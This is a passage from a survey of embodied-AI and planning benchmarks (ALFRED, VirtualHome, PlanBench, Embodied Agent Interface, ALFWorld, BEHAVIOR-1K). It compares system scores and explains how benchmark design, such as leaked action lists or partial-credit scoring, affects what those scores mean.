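The first agent was a neural network that read the instructions and the current image and directly predicted the next action and mask. Shridhar and colleagues trained it to imitate the demonstrations. Their best version, which also learned to estimate how much of the task it had finished, completed 4.0% of the test tasks in seen rooms and 0.4% in unseen rooms. On the validation tasks in seen rooms, most of its few successes were on the simplest chores. It completed 9.6% of the tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp and 7.0% of those that involved moving one object, but under 1% of those that involved two objects or a movable container.

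Its goal-condition success in unseen rooms was 7.0%, but a version that received no images and another that received no instructions each scored 6.6%. A partial score this low is therefore poor evidence that an agent understood anything.

The researchers also tested each subgoal on its own by replaying the demonstration up to the start of the subgoal and then letting the agent take over. The table shows path-length-weighted success, in per cent, on the validation tasks.

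| Subgoal | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | 51 | 22 |
| Pick up | 32 | 21 |
| Put down | 81 | 46 |
| Slice | 25 | 12 |
| Clean | 81 | 57 |
| Heat | 85 | 89 |
| Cool | 88 | 92 |
| Switch on or off | 100 | 32 |
| Average | 68 | 46 |

Heating requires the most interactions with objects, but it was one of the easiest subgoals because microwaves look much alike and the sequence of actions hardly depends on what is being heated. Even the agent without instructions succeeded at heating 86% of the time in unseen rooms. Walking to the right place and marking a small object were much harder because they depend on the room.

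Five people attempted 100 of the unseen test tasks between them, using a keyboard and mouse under the same restrictions. They succeeded in 91%, and their path-length-weighted success was 86%. With only 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 96%. The result shows that the instructions are usually clear enough and that the first agent failed mainly because of its own limitations.

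### What raised the scores

In the first ALFRED challenge, the winning team from Tohoku University raised success in unseen rooms to 4.5%. The table shows some later progress on the official test. All these systems received the step-by-step instructions. The EPO scores come from Zhao and colleagues and the rest from Qian and colleagues.

| System | Main approach | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
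| First baseline (2019) | One network from images to actions | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| E.T. (2021) | A larger network of the same general kind | 38.4% | 8.6% |
| FILM (2022) | A map and separate modules | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Prompter (2022) | A map and a prompted language model | 51.2% | 45.3% |
| DISCO (2024) | A richer map and learned fine movements | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| EPO (2024) | Two trained language models, for subgoals and actions | 64.8% | 62.4% |
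| ThinkBot (2025) | A language model that fills in missing steps | 62.7% | 57.8% |
| ESCAPE (2026) | A lasting spatial memory and flexible routes | 65.1% | 60.8% |

The change from E.T. to FILM is the most informative. E.T. did well in rooms it had trained in, but its success rate fell by more than three quarters in new ones. FILM did worse than E.T. in familiar rooms, but almost as well in new rooms as in familiar ones. A single network like E.T. can learn where things tend to be in the training rooms, whereas a mapping system like FILM maps each room as it moves through it.

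*OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system works. One network estimates the distance to each point in the image, and another outlines and names the objects. The program uses both to place the objects on a floor plan, which it updates after every step. GPT-4 divides the request into subtasks, and another prompted model chooses skills such as "go to the table" or "explore". An ordinary route-finding algorithm converts each destination into steps and turns. If the task requires a potato and the floor plan doesn't show one, the agent explores until it finds one.

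An agent's memory of the room matters a great deal. When Qian and colleagues removed the part of ESCAPE that carries its spatial memory from one step to the next, success on the unseen validation tasks fell from 61.3% to 27.2%. When they gave the full system perfect object outlines, success rose only to 63.8%. Shi and colleagues found in 2024 that perception and low-level action were the main bottlenecks, but for ESCAPE at least, outlining objects accurately is no longer a major obstacle.

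The new systems are also more efficient, which the plain success rate does not measure. ESCAPE and ThinkBot are only three points apart in success rate on unseen tasks, but their path-length-weighted scores are 46.8% and 26.9%. ESCAPE keeps checking for usable objects as it walks, so if it passes a closer potato, it takes that one and abandons the planned route. An earlier system called ABP completed 15.4% of the unseen tasks but had a weighted score of 1.1%, so its successful attempts typically took more than ten times as many actions as the demonstrations.

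#### How much planning is left?

Step-by-step instructions contain the plan, but they help strong systems only a little on ALFRED, which suggests that planning is not the main difficulty. Without them, ESCAPE falls from 60.8% to 56.0% in unseen rooms and DISCO from 56.5% to 54.7%. The likely reason is that ALFRED has only seven task types, so a system that has identified the type, the object and the destination can fill in a standard sequence of subgoals. Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *RePlan-Bot* that many modular systems do this, and that the templates fail when, for example, a sponge is inside a closed cabinet and the plan has no step for opening it.

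ALFRED tests planning more heavily when a system has not trained on the demonstrations. *AtomTree* (2026) uses a language model with a record of the room's state and past actions, and its only instruction is the one-sentence goal. It completes 41.2% of the unseen test tasks, compared with 13.5% for the best previous system of this type. ALFRED can therefore test general knowledge of chores in one system and learned templates in another.

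#### The best official score

The highest published success rate on the official unseen test appears to be EPO's 62.35%, about 29 points below the human reference. ESCAPE scores higher than EPO in seen rooms and 1.6 points lower in unseen rooms, a difference that chance alone could produce on a test of this size.

Claims of a new record need checking. ESCAPE's comparison omits EPO, and Gong and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in May 2026 with 44.79% in unseen rooms given only the goal, a month after ESCAPE had reported 56.04% under the same condition. Published scores for older systems also disagree. For CAPEAM, Zhao and colleagues report 50.4%, taken from the leaderboard, while Qian and colleagues list 46.1%, probably because the developers submitted more than one version.

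### Conversations and scanned homes

TEACh (2021) replaces ALFRED's one-way instructions with dialogue. The researchers recorded pairs of people working in the same family of simulated rooms. The Commander knew the task, and the Follower controlled the robot and could ask questions. In one version of the test, an agent reads the finished conversation and has to carry out the whole task. The language is harder than ALFRED's because the relevant information is spread over many messages and may include corrections. The agent doesn't have to decide when to ask a question, since the people in the recording already did. ALFRED's *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge* paired this version with ALFRED to encourage agents that could handle both.

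ReALFRED (2024) keeps ALFRED's free-form instructions and ready-made actions, and its grasping is no more realistic. It replaces ALFRED's single artist-made rooms with larger, multi-room homes captured from real buildings in 3D. Existing ALFRED methods scored lower on every measure in these homes. Larger homes require more searching, and scanned surfaces look different from drawn ones, so the drop reflects both a longer task and greater visual realism.

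### Different tests under the same name

Many recent papers report results "on ALFRED" without using the official test. *PokeGym* (2026), which is mainly about a 3D game, uses 174 validation tasks and leaves out the simple pick-and-place type. It reports goal-condition success, which is never lower than full-task success and usually higher. *DAIL* (2025) tests only the "go to" subgoal. The demonstration brings the agent to the starting point, and the agent then follows one instruction, such as moving to the other side of the couch. This is a reasonable test of navigation, but success means only that the agent reached one place.

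Other papers change what the agent receives. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives it a structured list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres, as well as camera images. The official rules forbid such a list, which removes much of the work of recognising objects. The paper also uses only seven tasks, one of each type, so a single extra success raises the score by 14 percentage points. Each episode can last 200 steps, compared with 1,000 in the original. These choices suit the paper's purpose of comparing ways to build an agent under equal conditions, but they mean its scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard. EmbodiedBench, another test for vision-language models, reuses ALFRED's chores with its own set of commands.

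Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested current general-purpose models on 20 ALFRED cases and 20 from ALFWorld's visual version. The models write short programs that call ready-made functions for searching, navigating, handling objects and remembering. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 of the 40 cases and GPT-6 Astra 29, while the three open-weight models completed four to eight. Gemini's 75% success rate is not directly comparable with EPO's 62%, because EPO had no search or navigation functions from the test's designers and faced a much larger set of tasks. The result is good evidence that the best general models can organise these chores given such tools.

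A new interface can also cause new kinds of failure. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, the agent had to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bath. A DeepSeek model cleaned the soap and put it in "Bathtub", but met only one of the three goal conditions. The simulator represents the tub and its basin as separate objects, and the goal required "BathtubBasin". Gemini 3.8 Flash also used "Bathtub" at first, then moved the soap to the basin and met all three conditions.

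## What do text and program benchmarks measure?

ALFRED's simulator completes the grasp, but the agent still has to find the object in an image. Text and program benchmarks remove the visual search too, so they measure whether a system can choose suitable steps and put them in a workable order. VirtualHome, PlanBench and ALFWorld test this in different ways, and all three take few resources to run. However, a high score is informative only if the text given to the system doesn't reveal the answer, and ALFWorld's text largely reveals it.

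### Household programs in VirtualHome

In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) wanted descriptions of housework complete enough for a robot to follow. People usually leave out obvious steps; for example, they may not mention sitting down when they explain how to watch television. The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers to describe everyday activities, then had workers turn the descriptions into programs using an adapted version of Scratch, a block-based programming tool for children.

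The program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on the sofa, and watch the television. Each object has a number, so the character watches the same television that it switched on.

The collection has 2,821 programs, which serve as reference answers and average 11.6 steps each. Crowdworkers reviewed a sample of 100 and rated 64% as complete, 28% as missing minor steps and 8% as missing a crucial step, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

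The VirtualHome simulator plans the character's walking route, plays a ready-made animation for each action and selects which of several similar objects a step refers to. If a program mentions an object that the home lacks, the simulator adds it before the program starts. Language-model research has mostly used VirtualHome without its images, according to *CausGround* (2026), which adapts it into a visual test. In that version, a "long" task has 11 to 22 actions.

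### A plan that runs and a plan that works

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested whether language models could write such programs without any training on VirtualHome. The model saw one example activity with its steps, then the name of a new activity, such as "make breakfast". It received no information about the home. The researchers used 88 activities and scored the plans in two ways:

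- *Executability* is the share of plans that the simulator can carry out. Each step must use an allowed action and a known object, and its preconditions must hold. The character can't take milk from a closed fridge.
- *Correctness* is how often people agree that the steps would complete the activity. Ten people judged each plan.

A plan can run without achieving its task. For example, a program that just sends the character wandering around the house runs without errors but achieves nothing. A sensible plan can also fail to run. VirtualHome can't execute "microwave the chocolate milk" as written because it has no action called "microwave".

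| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 with translation into allowed steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| People using the block tool | 100% | 70.1% |

GPT-2's plans ran in the simulator more often than GPT-3's, mainly because GPT-2 tended to copy the example it was given, which was for a different activity. GPT-3 wrote better plans, but in words the simulator could not interpret.

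To fix this, the researchers used a second language model to replace each phrase with the most similar of 47,522 allowed steps before GPT-3 wrote the next one. They also chose an example close to the new activity. Most plans then ran, but fewer were correct than before. Some instructions, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, don't fit into one allowed step, and some plans stopped early because VirtualHome had no suitable action.

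GPT-3's original plans scored higher on correctness than people's, but people had to build their programs from a fixed set of blocks, while GPT-3 could generate any text. The higher score therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 had more knowledge of housework.

The larger problem is that correctness depends on human opinion. Huang and colleagues also used an automatic measure, which compares the order of steps in a plan with a human-written program. Two people's programs for the same activity never scored above 0.489 out of 1 when compared with each other, so a good plan can score badly because it differs from the reference. A machine can check a plan properly only if it has a formal statement of the goal.

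### Exact checking in PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) takes its problems from automated planning, a field that has long stated problems formally. Each problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end and the available actions. In Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges blocks on a table, the only precondition for the action "put down" is that the hand is holding the block. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty.

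A program translates the problem into English for the language model and the model's reply back into formal actions. A validator then carries out the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and, at the end, whether the plan reached the goal.

In one problem, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block stands on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on top of red. The shortest plan has four steps: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan had six steps because it also took red off blue and put it on the table. The validator accepted this plan because it reaches the goal, but a comparison with the reference text would have penalised it.

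PlanBench also has *obfuscated* versions, which replace names such as "block" and "pick up" with misleading words or random strings. The logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program is unaffected, but a language model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks will do worse.

In the original results, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 Blocksworld problems. The best recent models do far better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used four of PlanBench's problem sets, two of them obfuscated, with three runs of 50 problems each. Gemini 3 Flash solved between 96.8% and 99.2% without help.

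In the same test, GPT-5.4 solved only 7.3% to 49.3% of the problems when it wrote the plans itself, but 90% to 100% when it wrote the problem in PDDL and a planning program solved it. The low scores are questionable because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% without a planner. The settings or the grading may be responsible. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to compare each plan with a reference answer, and it could reject a valid plan that differs from the reference. PlanBench's own validator would accept such a plan.

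Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a stricter and harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validator. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The table shows how many of the new problems each system solved. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

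| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can now plan, at least when they receive every fact and rule in writing. Remembering the original puzzles doesn't fully explain their success. Gemini often recognised the original puzzle behind the random names in four domains, but in the other four it solved only seven fewer problems with the random names than with the original ones. The conventional planner still needs much less computation, since it can solve some of the problems in seconds on one ordinary processor.

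Plan length is a poor guide to difficulty here. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan in a domain about lifts, where each passenger needs the same few actions.

### Four tests of household planning

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) applies formal checking to household tasks. It includes 338 VirtualHome instructions, averaging 8.8 steps, and 100 BEHAVIOR activities, averaging 14.6 steps. The BEHAVIOR part involves no motor control. It runs in a symbolic simulator that the researchers built with 30 ready-made actions, and the model receives the scene as a list of facts.

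Embodied Agent Interface writes goals in *linear temporal logic*, a notation that can state what must be true and in what order things must happen. VirtualHome needs this notation because some activities, such as petting a cat, leave no lasting change to check at the end. The notation also allows for alternatives. If the goal is one apple in each of two jars, either apple can go in either jar. An average BEHAVIOR activity has more than 4,000 acceptable combinations.

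The benchmark then splits planning into four tests.

| Test | What the model receives | What it writes | How the program scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The starting state and a request in English | A formal goal | Overlap with the correct goal |
| Subgoal decomposition | The starting state and the goal | A series of intermediate states | A search program fills in the actions, and the simulator runs them |
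| Action sequencing | The starting state, the goal and the rules for each action | A list of actions | The simulator runs them |
| Transition modelling | The state, the goal and the names of the actions | Preconditions and effects for each action | Overlap with experts' rules, and whether a planner can find a plan using the model's rules |

Goal interpretation means translating the instruction "clean the fridge" into the condition that the fridge is not stained. Subgoal decomposition means listing the intermediate states, which might be that the cloth is soaked, then that it is in the hand, then that the fridge is clean. Action sequencing means listing the individual actions, and transition modelling means stating the rule that wiping requires a wet cloth.

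In action sequencing, the program also records why a plan failed. The table gives the percentage of BEHAVIOR plans with each type of error for two of the stronger models in the original test.

| Result or error | Meaning or example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Taking something from a closed box | 25 | 6 |
| Wrong order | Doing a necessary step too late | 5 | 0 |
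| Affordance error | Using an object in a way it doesn't allow | 1 | 2 |
| Additional step | Opening a box that is already open | 2 | 3 |
| Hallucination | Naming an object or action that doesn't exist | 0 | 0 |
| Plan runs to the end | | 69 | 91 |
| Plan reaches the goal | | 60 | 81 |

The last two rows make the same distinction as the 2022 study, but a machine now checks both measures. About one plan in ten ran without errors but did not reach the goal.

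The breakdown also shows when a low score has little to do with planning. On VirtualHome, o1-preview reached the goal in only 65.2% of tasks, while the generally weaker Mistral Large reached it in 78.4%. But 6.6% of o1-preview's answers were in a format the program could not read, and 11.5% named objects or actions that don't exist.

Models show a different weakness when they interpret goals. For "serve a meal", every model's goal put the chicken on the table, while the correct goal puts it on a plate. For "drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer in the goal, although opening the freezer is only an intermediate step. The chicken error partly reflects ordinary usage, since people do say "put the chicken on the table", but a robot that took the phrase literally would put the food directly on the table and make a mess.

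Transition modelling needs both of its scores because a model's rules can lead to a plan without being accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules for VirtualHome led to a plan in 91.9% of tasks, the highest rate of any model, but scored only 34.1% for matching the experts' rules. Li and colleagues found that models often leave out preconditions. For example, omitting the requirement that a fridge be open makes planning easier, but the resulting plan may fail in the simulator.

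All 18 models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence about types of error than about current ability. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a variant of the common technique of generating several answers and keeping the one they best support. On VirtualHome, it raised action sequencing scores from 14.4% to 32.6% for one model and from 32.5% to 35.7% for another. Subgoal decomposition scores rose from 40.6% to 73.3% and from 58.0% to 63.0%, respectively. These gains support the technique, but both models remained well below the 2024 leaders.

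The benchmark also became a competition at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. *EAI Report*, the organisers' retrospective, presents the four tests as an alternative to a single success rate. According to the official page, *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, AxisTilted2 won in 2025 and there will be a second competition.

### Text games in ALFWorld

PlanBench and the Embodied Agent Interface give the model the whole starting state and require a complete answer. An ALFWorld agent gathers information gradually by moving around and opening things, and it can react to what it finds.

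In the games that Shridhar and colleagues built, a planning program called Fast Downward updates the room's PDDL facts after every command, and a text generator fills in a template to report the result. If a command fails or changes nothing, the game prints "Nothing happens."

Suppose the task is to heat a mug and put it on the coffee table. The agent finds the mug, takes it, types "go to microwave 1" and "heat mug 1 with microwave 1", goes to the coffee table and puts the mug down. The "heat" command replaces the eight actions an ALFRED agent needs at the microwave, so the agent can't get them in the wrong order.

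ALFWorld has 3,553 training games and two sets of test games, 140 in seen rooms and 134 in unseen rooms. It comes with an *expert*, a hand-written program that divides each task into subgoals and can read the game's internal facts. Researchers commonly treat success in these games as evidence of real planning. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes ALFWorld as a test of long-horizon planning and of keeping track of what actions change. In that paper, an agent trained first to predict the game's replies and then to complete the tasks solves 81.8% of the games in unseen rooms.

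### A fixed script solves every unseen game

Chen and Chen showed in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (November 2026) that ALFWorld requires much less than this. Their script, Patrol, first counts how often each type of object appears in each place in the training games. In a new room, it visits places in order of those counts, opens whatever is closed, and checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it follows a fixed routine for the task type, such as take, clean and place.

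For "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", the Patrol script looks in cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds a bowl in the last one and finishes in ten steps. It solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps. The benchmark's own expert solved 90.3% of them, even though it has access to internal facts. In rooms from training, Patrol solved 138 of 140 games and the expert solved 83.6%. In one of Patrol's two failures, the script ran out of steps because the ladle it needed was on a dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in the search order.

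Patrol tracks only its place in the routine, and does not reason about the room or change its plan. A system trained on ALFWorld could therefore succeed by learning six short routines and where objects are usually found.

#### How the list of allowed actions leaks the state

An agent can get even Patrol's single fact without reading the room description. Many trained agents receive a list of every command the game will currently accept. The list is meant to help with wording, but it also reveals where the target is. When the agent reaches cabinet 4, the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there.

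Chen and Chen tested this with a second version of Patrol that reads only the list, and it also solved all 134 unseen games. They then added decoys, so that the list included taking the target at every location. The list-reading version then solved 18.7% of the games, while the version that reads the descriptions still solved all of them.

Shridhar and colleagues encountered a related problem when they built ALFWorld. Their first agents chose from a list of valid commands, learned little common sense and failed every task in the visual simulator. They switched to an agent that writes its commands word by word. But the later software used to train the agents in the audit supplies a list of valid commands at every step.

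The table shows how three of those agents did on the unseen games. All are versions of the open model Qwen2.5 that learned ALFWorld by trial and error. GiGPO and GRPO are the training methods, and 7B and 1.5B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Condition | GiGPO-7B | GiGPO-1.5B | GRPO-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8% | 79.1% | 60.5% |
| Every observation emptied | 74.6% | 52.2% | 18.7% |
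| Decoys in the action list | 83.6% | 61.2% | 49.3% |
| Observations emptied and decoys added | 23.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| 30% of object actions fail | 87.3% | 67.2% | 52.2% |
| True hint about the target's location | 99.3% | 91.8% | 77.6% |
| False hint | 64.9% | 61.9% | 38.8% |

GiGPO-7B still solves three quarters of the games without the room descriptions, because the list contains enough information. It also does fairly well with a misleading list, because it can use the descriptions instead. It fails mostly when it can rely on neither. GRPO-1.5B depends much more on the descriptions, but an ordinary success rate would show only that it is the weaker agent.

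To measure this more directly, Chen and Chen edited single moments in a game and checked whether the agent changed its next action. For each edit, they calculated

R = σ × [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)]

where π is the probability that the agent chooses A, the action whose correctness the edit changes. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. GiGPO-7B scored 0.50 for edits to the description and 0.25 for edits to the list. GiGPO-1.5B scored 0.24 and 0.44, so it relied more on the list.

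The researchers could not simply remove the list, because without it no agent solved any games. One reason is that the list supplies the exact names of objects. GiGPO-7B, for example, typed "coffee table 1", but the game accepts only "coffeetable 1".

#### What the silent-failure test adds

Decoys and emptied observations show where an agent gets its information, but not whether it notices that an action has failed. ALFWorld rarely tests the latter, because a valid command always works.

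In the silent-failure test, each valid action on an object has a 30% chance of changing nothing, and the only sign of failure is the reply "Nothing happens." Patrol's score dropped from 100% to 33.6% because it continues as if every action had worked. One extra rule, to repeat any action that gets this reply, restored the score to 100% and added fewer than two steps per game.

GiGPO-7B immediately repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. Its success rate fell only to 87.3%, because it usually discovered the problem later, when the next command was not available. But its games took 7.4 more steps on average, and the success rate alone would not have shown this weakness. PlanBench also tests unexpected changes, but the prompt reports the change, so the model only has to make a new plan.

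#### How far the audit reaches

Chen and Chen note that they ran each agent only once per game, with the prompt from its training. They also caution that agents trained without an action list, or by copying expert examples, may use their input differently. Decoys and silent failures never occur in normal training, so an agent may fail because they are unfamiliar rather than because it can't read. Chen and Chen propose training an agent on such altered games to separate the two explanations. Patrol works partly because ALFWorld places objects predictably, and it would do worse in homes where their locations are harder to predict.

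The Patrol result is the strongest part of the audit because it doesn't depend on any model's training. It mainly affects how to interpret scores from systems trained on ALFWorld. Patrol got its search order from the training games and its routines from its programmers. A language model that hasn't trained on ALFWorld has to supply both from general knowledge, and Qwen2.5-7B solved only 18.7% of the unseen games without that training. Success without such training is therefore better evidence of household common sense, although the action list can still reveal the target.

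### Why test planning in text?

These tests are fast. The whole audit takes 15 to 40 minutes per agent on a single graphics processor. Shridhar and colleagues could run about seven times as many training episodes per second in text as in the visual simulator.

A formal goal also makes the scoring exact. A validator accepts any plan that works and rejects any that doesn't, however convincing it sounds. VirtualHome lacked exact scoring when people had to judge the plans, and La Malfa and colleagues partly gave it up by using a language model as the judge.

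Testing in text also separates errors in logic from errors in perception and movement. If a model leaves out the step of opening the fridge in the Embodied Agent Interface, a blurred image or a weak grip can't be the cause, whereas the same failure in ALFRED could have several explanations.

Researchers can also change one fact at a time and know exactly how the right answer changes. Renaming every object in PlanBench or adding one false entry to ALFWorld's action list takes a few lines of code, while changing a camera image as precisely is much harder. ALFWorld is simple enough for a script to solve, but that simplicity also made the problem easy to discover.

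Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. A plan that leaves the fridge closed would fail even on a robot with perfect vision and grip, but a robot following a plan that passes the test would still have to recognise the mug, reach it and notice if it slipped.

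## What do long-horizon household benchmarks add?

Long-horizon household benchmarks require an agent to complete a whole activity, so it has to find and handle many objects, remember what it has already done, and keep working for minutes. This tests memory and persistence far more than a LIBERO task or an ALFWorld game does. But each benchmark leaves out part of the job. BEHAVIOR-1K keeps motor control and physics, but entrants in its competition train on a fixed list of tasks. LongAct uses free-form requests but removes motor control. CookBench has the most detailed cooking of the three, but no published result shows an agent completing its recipes alone.

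### What people want robots to do

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked the public which tasks they wanted robots to do, whereas in most benchmarks researchers choose the tasks themselves. The researchers collected candidate activities from three time-use surveys and from the titles of articles on WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. They then recruited 1,461 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to rate activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings.

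The average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious chores such as scrubbing the bathroom floor received the highest ratings, and pastimes such as playing games received the lowest. BEHAVIOR-1K consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version, BEHAVIOR-100.

The survey is a better basis for a benchmark than researchers' guesses, but it covers only activities the simulator could handle. Before the survey, Li and colleagues removed activities that involve other people or live animals, take more than a day, depend on taste or smell, or need unsupported physics, such as steaming clothes. The list therefore could not include feeding a pet or helping someone out of bed, even if many people wanted that help. The sample also included few of the people who might benefit most. Under 6% of participants reported a disability, and the researchers suggest separate surveys of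 disabled and older people.

### Goals in logic, and a simulator to check them

Crowdworkers defined each activity in BDDL, the notation modelled on PDDL, by listing its objects, starting facts and goal facts. For instance, a goal can be that the food is cooked and on top of a plate. The goal doesn't specify where on the plate the food should be or how the robot should get it there, so many different outcomes count as success.

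The definitions can also use general categories. If an activity calls for five pieces of edible fruit, the simulator can supply apples in one episode and bananas in another. An activity involves 3 to 47 objects, whereas Li and colleagues count two in a typical ALFRED chore.

The OmniGibson simulator uses an Nvidia physics engine to move objects, cloth and liquids, and approximates properties such as temperature, wetness and dirt mostly with simple rules. Food gets warmer next to an active heat source, and an apple counts as cooked at a different temperature from a chicken. Some rules replace one object with another, such as swapping dough in an oven for a pie when the dough reaches a set temperature.

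BEHAVIOR-1K therefore simulates the movement of objects more realistically than cooking. The extra physics is still essential, since more than half of the activities need cloth, liquids or similar features. Habitat 2.0, another household simulator, could support only 23% of the activities.

#### How grasping affected the first results

Li and colleagues first tested three activities: putting bottles and cups in a bin, storing items in a drawer, and wiping a table with a wet cloth. They trained agents by trial and error and rewarded them only for completing the whole activity.

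An agent that controlled the joints directly from camera images never succeeded. A second agent chose from six ready-made skills, such as "pick", "place" and "navigate", and succeeded in 42% to 77% of attempts, depending on the activity. Giving it a record of its last three observations raised this to between 55% and 88%. The largest gain was in collecting rubbish, where the bin looks the same no matter how many places the robot has already cleared.

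The ready-made skills made the task much easier. "Pick" fixed the object to the gripper once all the fingers touched it, and "navigate" moved the robot straight to any reachable destination. When the researchers made the second agent carry out every movement in full, its success rates fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points. When they also required it to hold objects by physical contact alone, it failed every time. Its decisions were good enough to complete the activities, but its skills had relied on objects being fixed to the gripper.

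These agents date from 2022, when an earlier version of the paper appeared, and they learned without demonstrations, so their scores are little guide to what current systems can do. The grasping result still helps in interpreting later scores, because the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge lets entrants change the robot's grasping mode. Two entries with the same score may have faced grasps of different difficulty.

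### The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The competition turned part of BEHAVIOR-1K into a standard test. For each task, it supplies 200 demonstrations in which a person steers the simulated robot. The 2026 edition has 20,000 demonstrations, totaling about 1,950 hours. The table combines the official rules with figures from He and colleagues, who compare the two editions.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
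| Tasks | 50 | 100, including the original 50 |
| Homes and other scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Average human demonstration | 397 seconds | 352 seconds |
| Time limit | 2 times the human average for the task | 1.5 times the human average |
| Hidden test episodes per task | 10 | 20 |
| Object outlines from the simulator | Allowed | Banned |

The average time limit fell from about 13 minutes in 2025 to just under 9 minutes in 2026, so a robot that drops a cup now has less time to find it and try again.

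In 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge had a separate track in which systems could get facts from the simulator, such as the exact position of a target object. The 2026 competition has no such track and bans this privileged information during the test, but entrants may still use simulator data in training.

Test episodes have the same tasks and formal goals as the demonstrations, but the robot starts in a different place and the objects start in different states. Entrants first report their own results on public episodes, and the organisers then run the top entries on hidden ones.

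The rules also forbid entrants from repeating an episode and submitting the best attempt. The simulator is not fully deterministic, so the same system can fail an episode once and succeed the next time. He et al. normally scored 0.613 on the public episodes and fully completed 40.9% of tasks. When they selected the best result for each episode from all their past tests, the score rose to 0.891 and full-task success to 79.5%.

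### How the q-score works

The competition ranks entries by *q-score*, the share of a task's goal conditions that hold when the episode ends. Suppose a task has four conditions:

1. The mug is in the cabinet.
2. The bowl is in the cabinet.
3. The table is clean.
4. The cloth is in the sink.

A robot puts away the mug, wipes the table and leaves the cloth in the sink, but drops the bowl on the floor. Three of the four conditions hold, so

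q = 3/4 = 0.75

Full-task success for the same episode is 0. Some goals can be met in more than one way, for example by putting both dishes in either of two cabinets. For these goals, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the program uses whichever version the robot came closest to meeting. The final score is the average over each task's episodes and then over all tasks.

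Partial credit lets researchers compare weak systems that rarely finish a task, but very different robots can have the same average score. A robot that always leaves out one of the four conditions scores 0.75 without ever finishing the task, and so does a robot that finishes the task in three quarters of its episodes and achieves nothing in the rest. The second robot is probably more useful to someone who wants the kitchen cleaned, so readers need the full-task success rate as well as the q-score.

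The q-score also weights all goal conditions equally and ignores everything else in the room. A robot that knocks over a lamp on the way to the sink loses no points unless the lamp is part of the goal. The organisers measure time, distance travelled and hand movement, but use them only to break ties.

### From 0.260 to 0.683 in a year

The table shows results on the hidden test episodes. The 2025 figures come from the official leaderboard. The 2026 figures are official results quoted by He and colleagues, whose team is IF1001.

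| Year and place | Team | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, second | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2026, first | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, second | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, third | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The winning scores can't be compared directly because the task sets and time limits differ. For example, the new tasks could have been easier, while the shorter limit made every task harder.

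Tests that He and colleagues ran themselves help separate these effects. On the 50 tasks from 2025, their system scored 0.588 and completed 38.1%. On the 50 new tasks, it scored 0.639 and completed 43.8%. The new tasks were therefore slightly easier for this system, but that explains only a small part of the rise, because the system scored more than twice as high as the 2025 winner on the original tasks, with less time.

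The winner's lead in 2026 also looks real. When He and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times, the q-score varied by about 0.008, much less than the gap of 0.068 between first and second place. The gap between second and third place is only 0.019, so their order is less certain.

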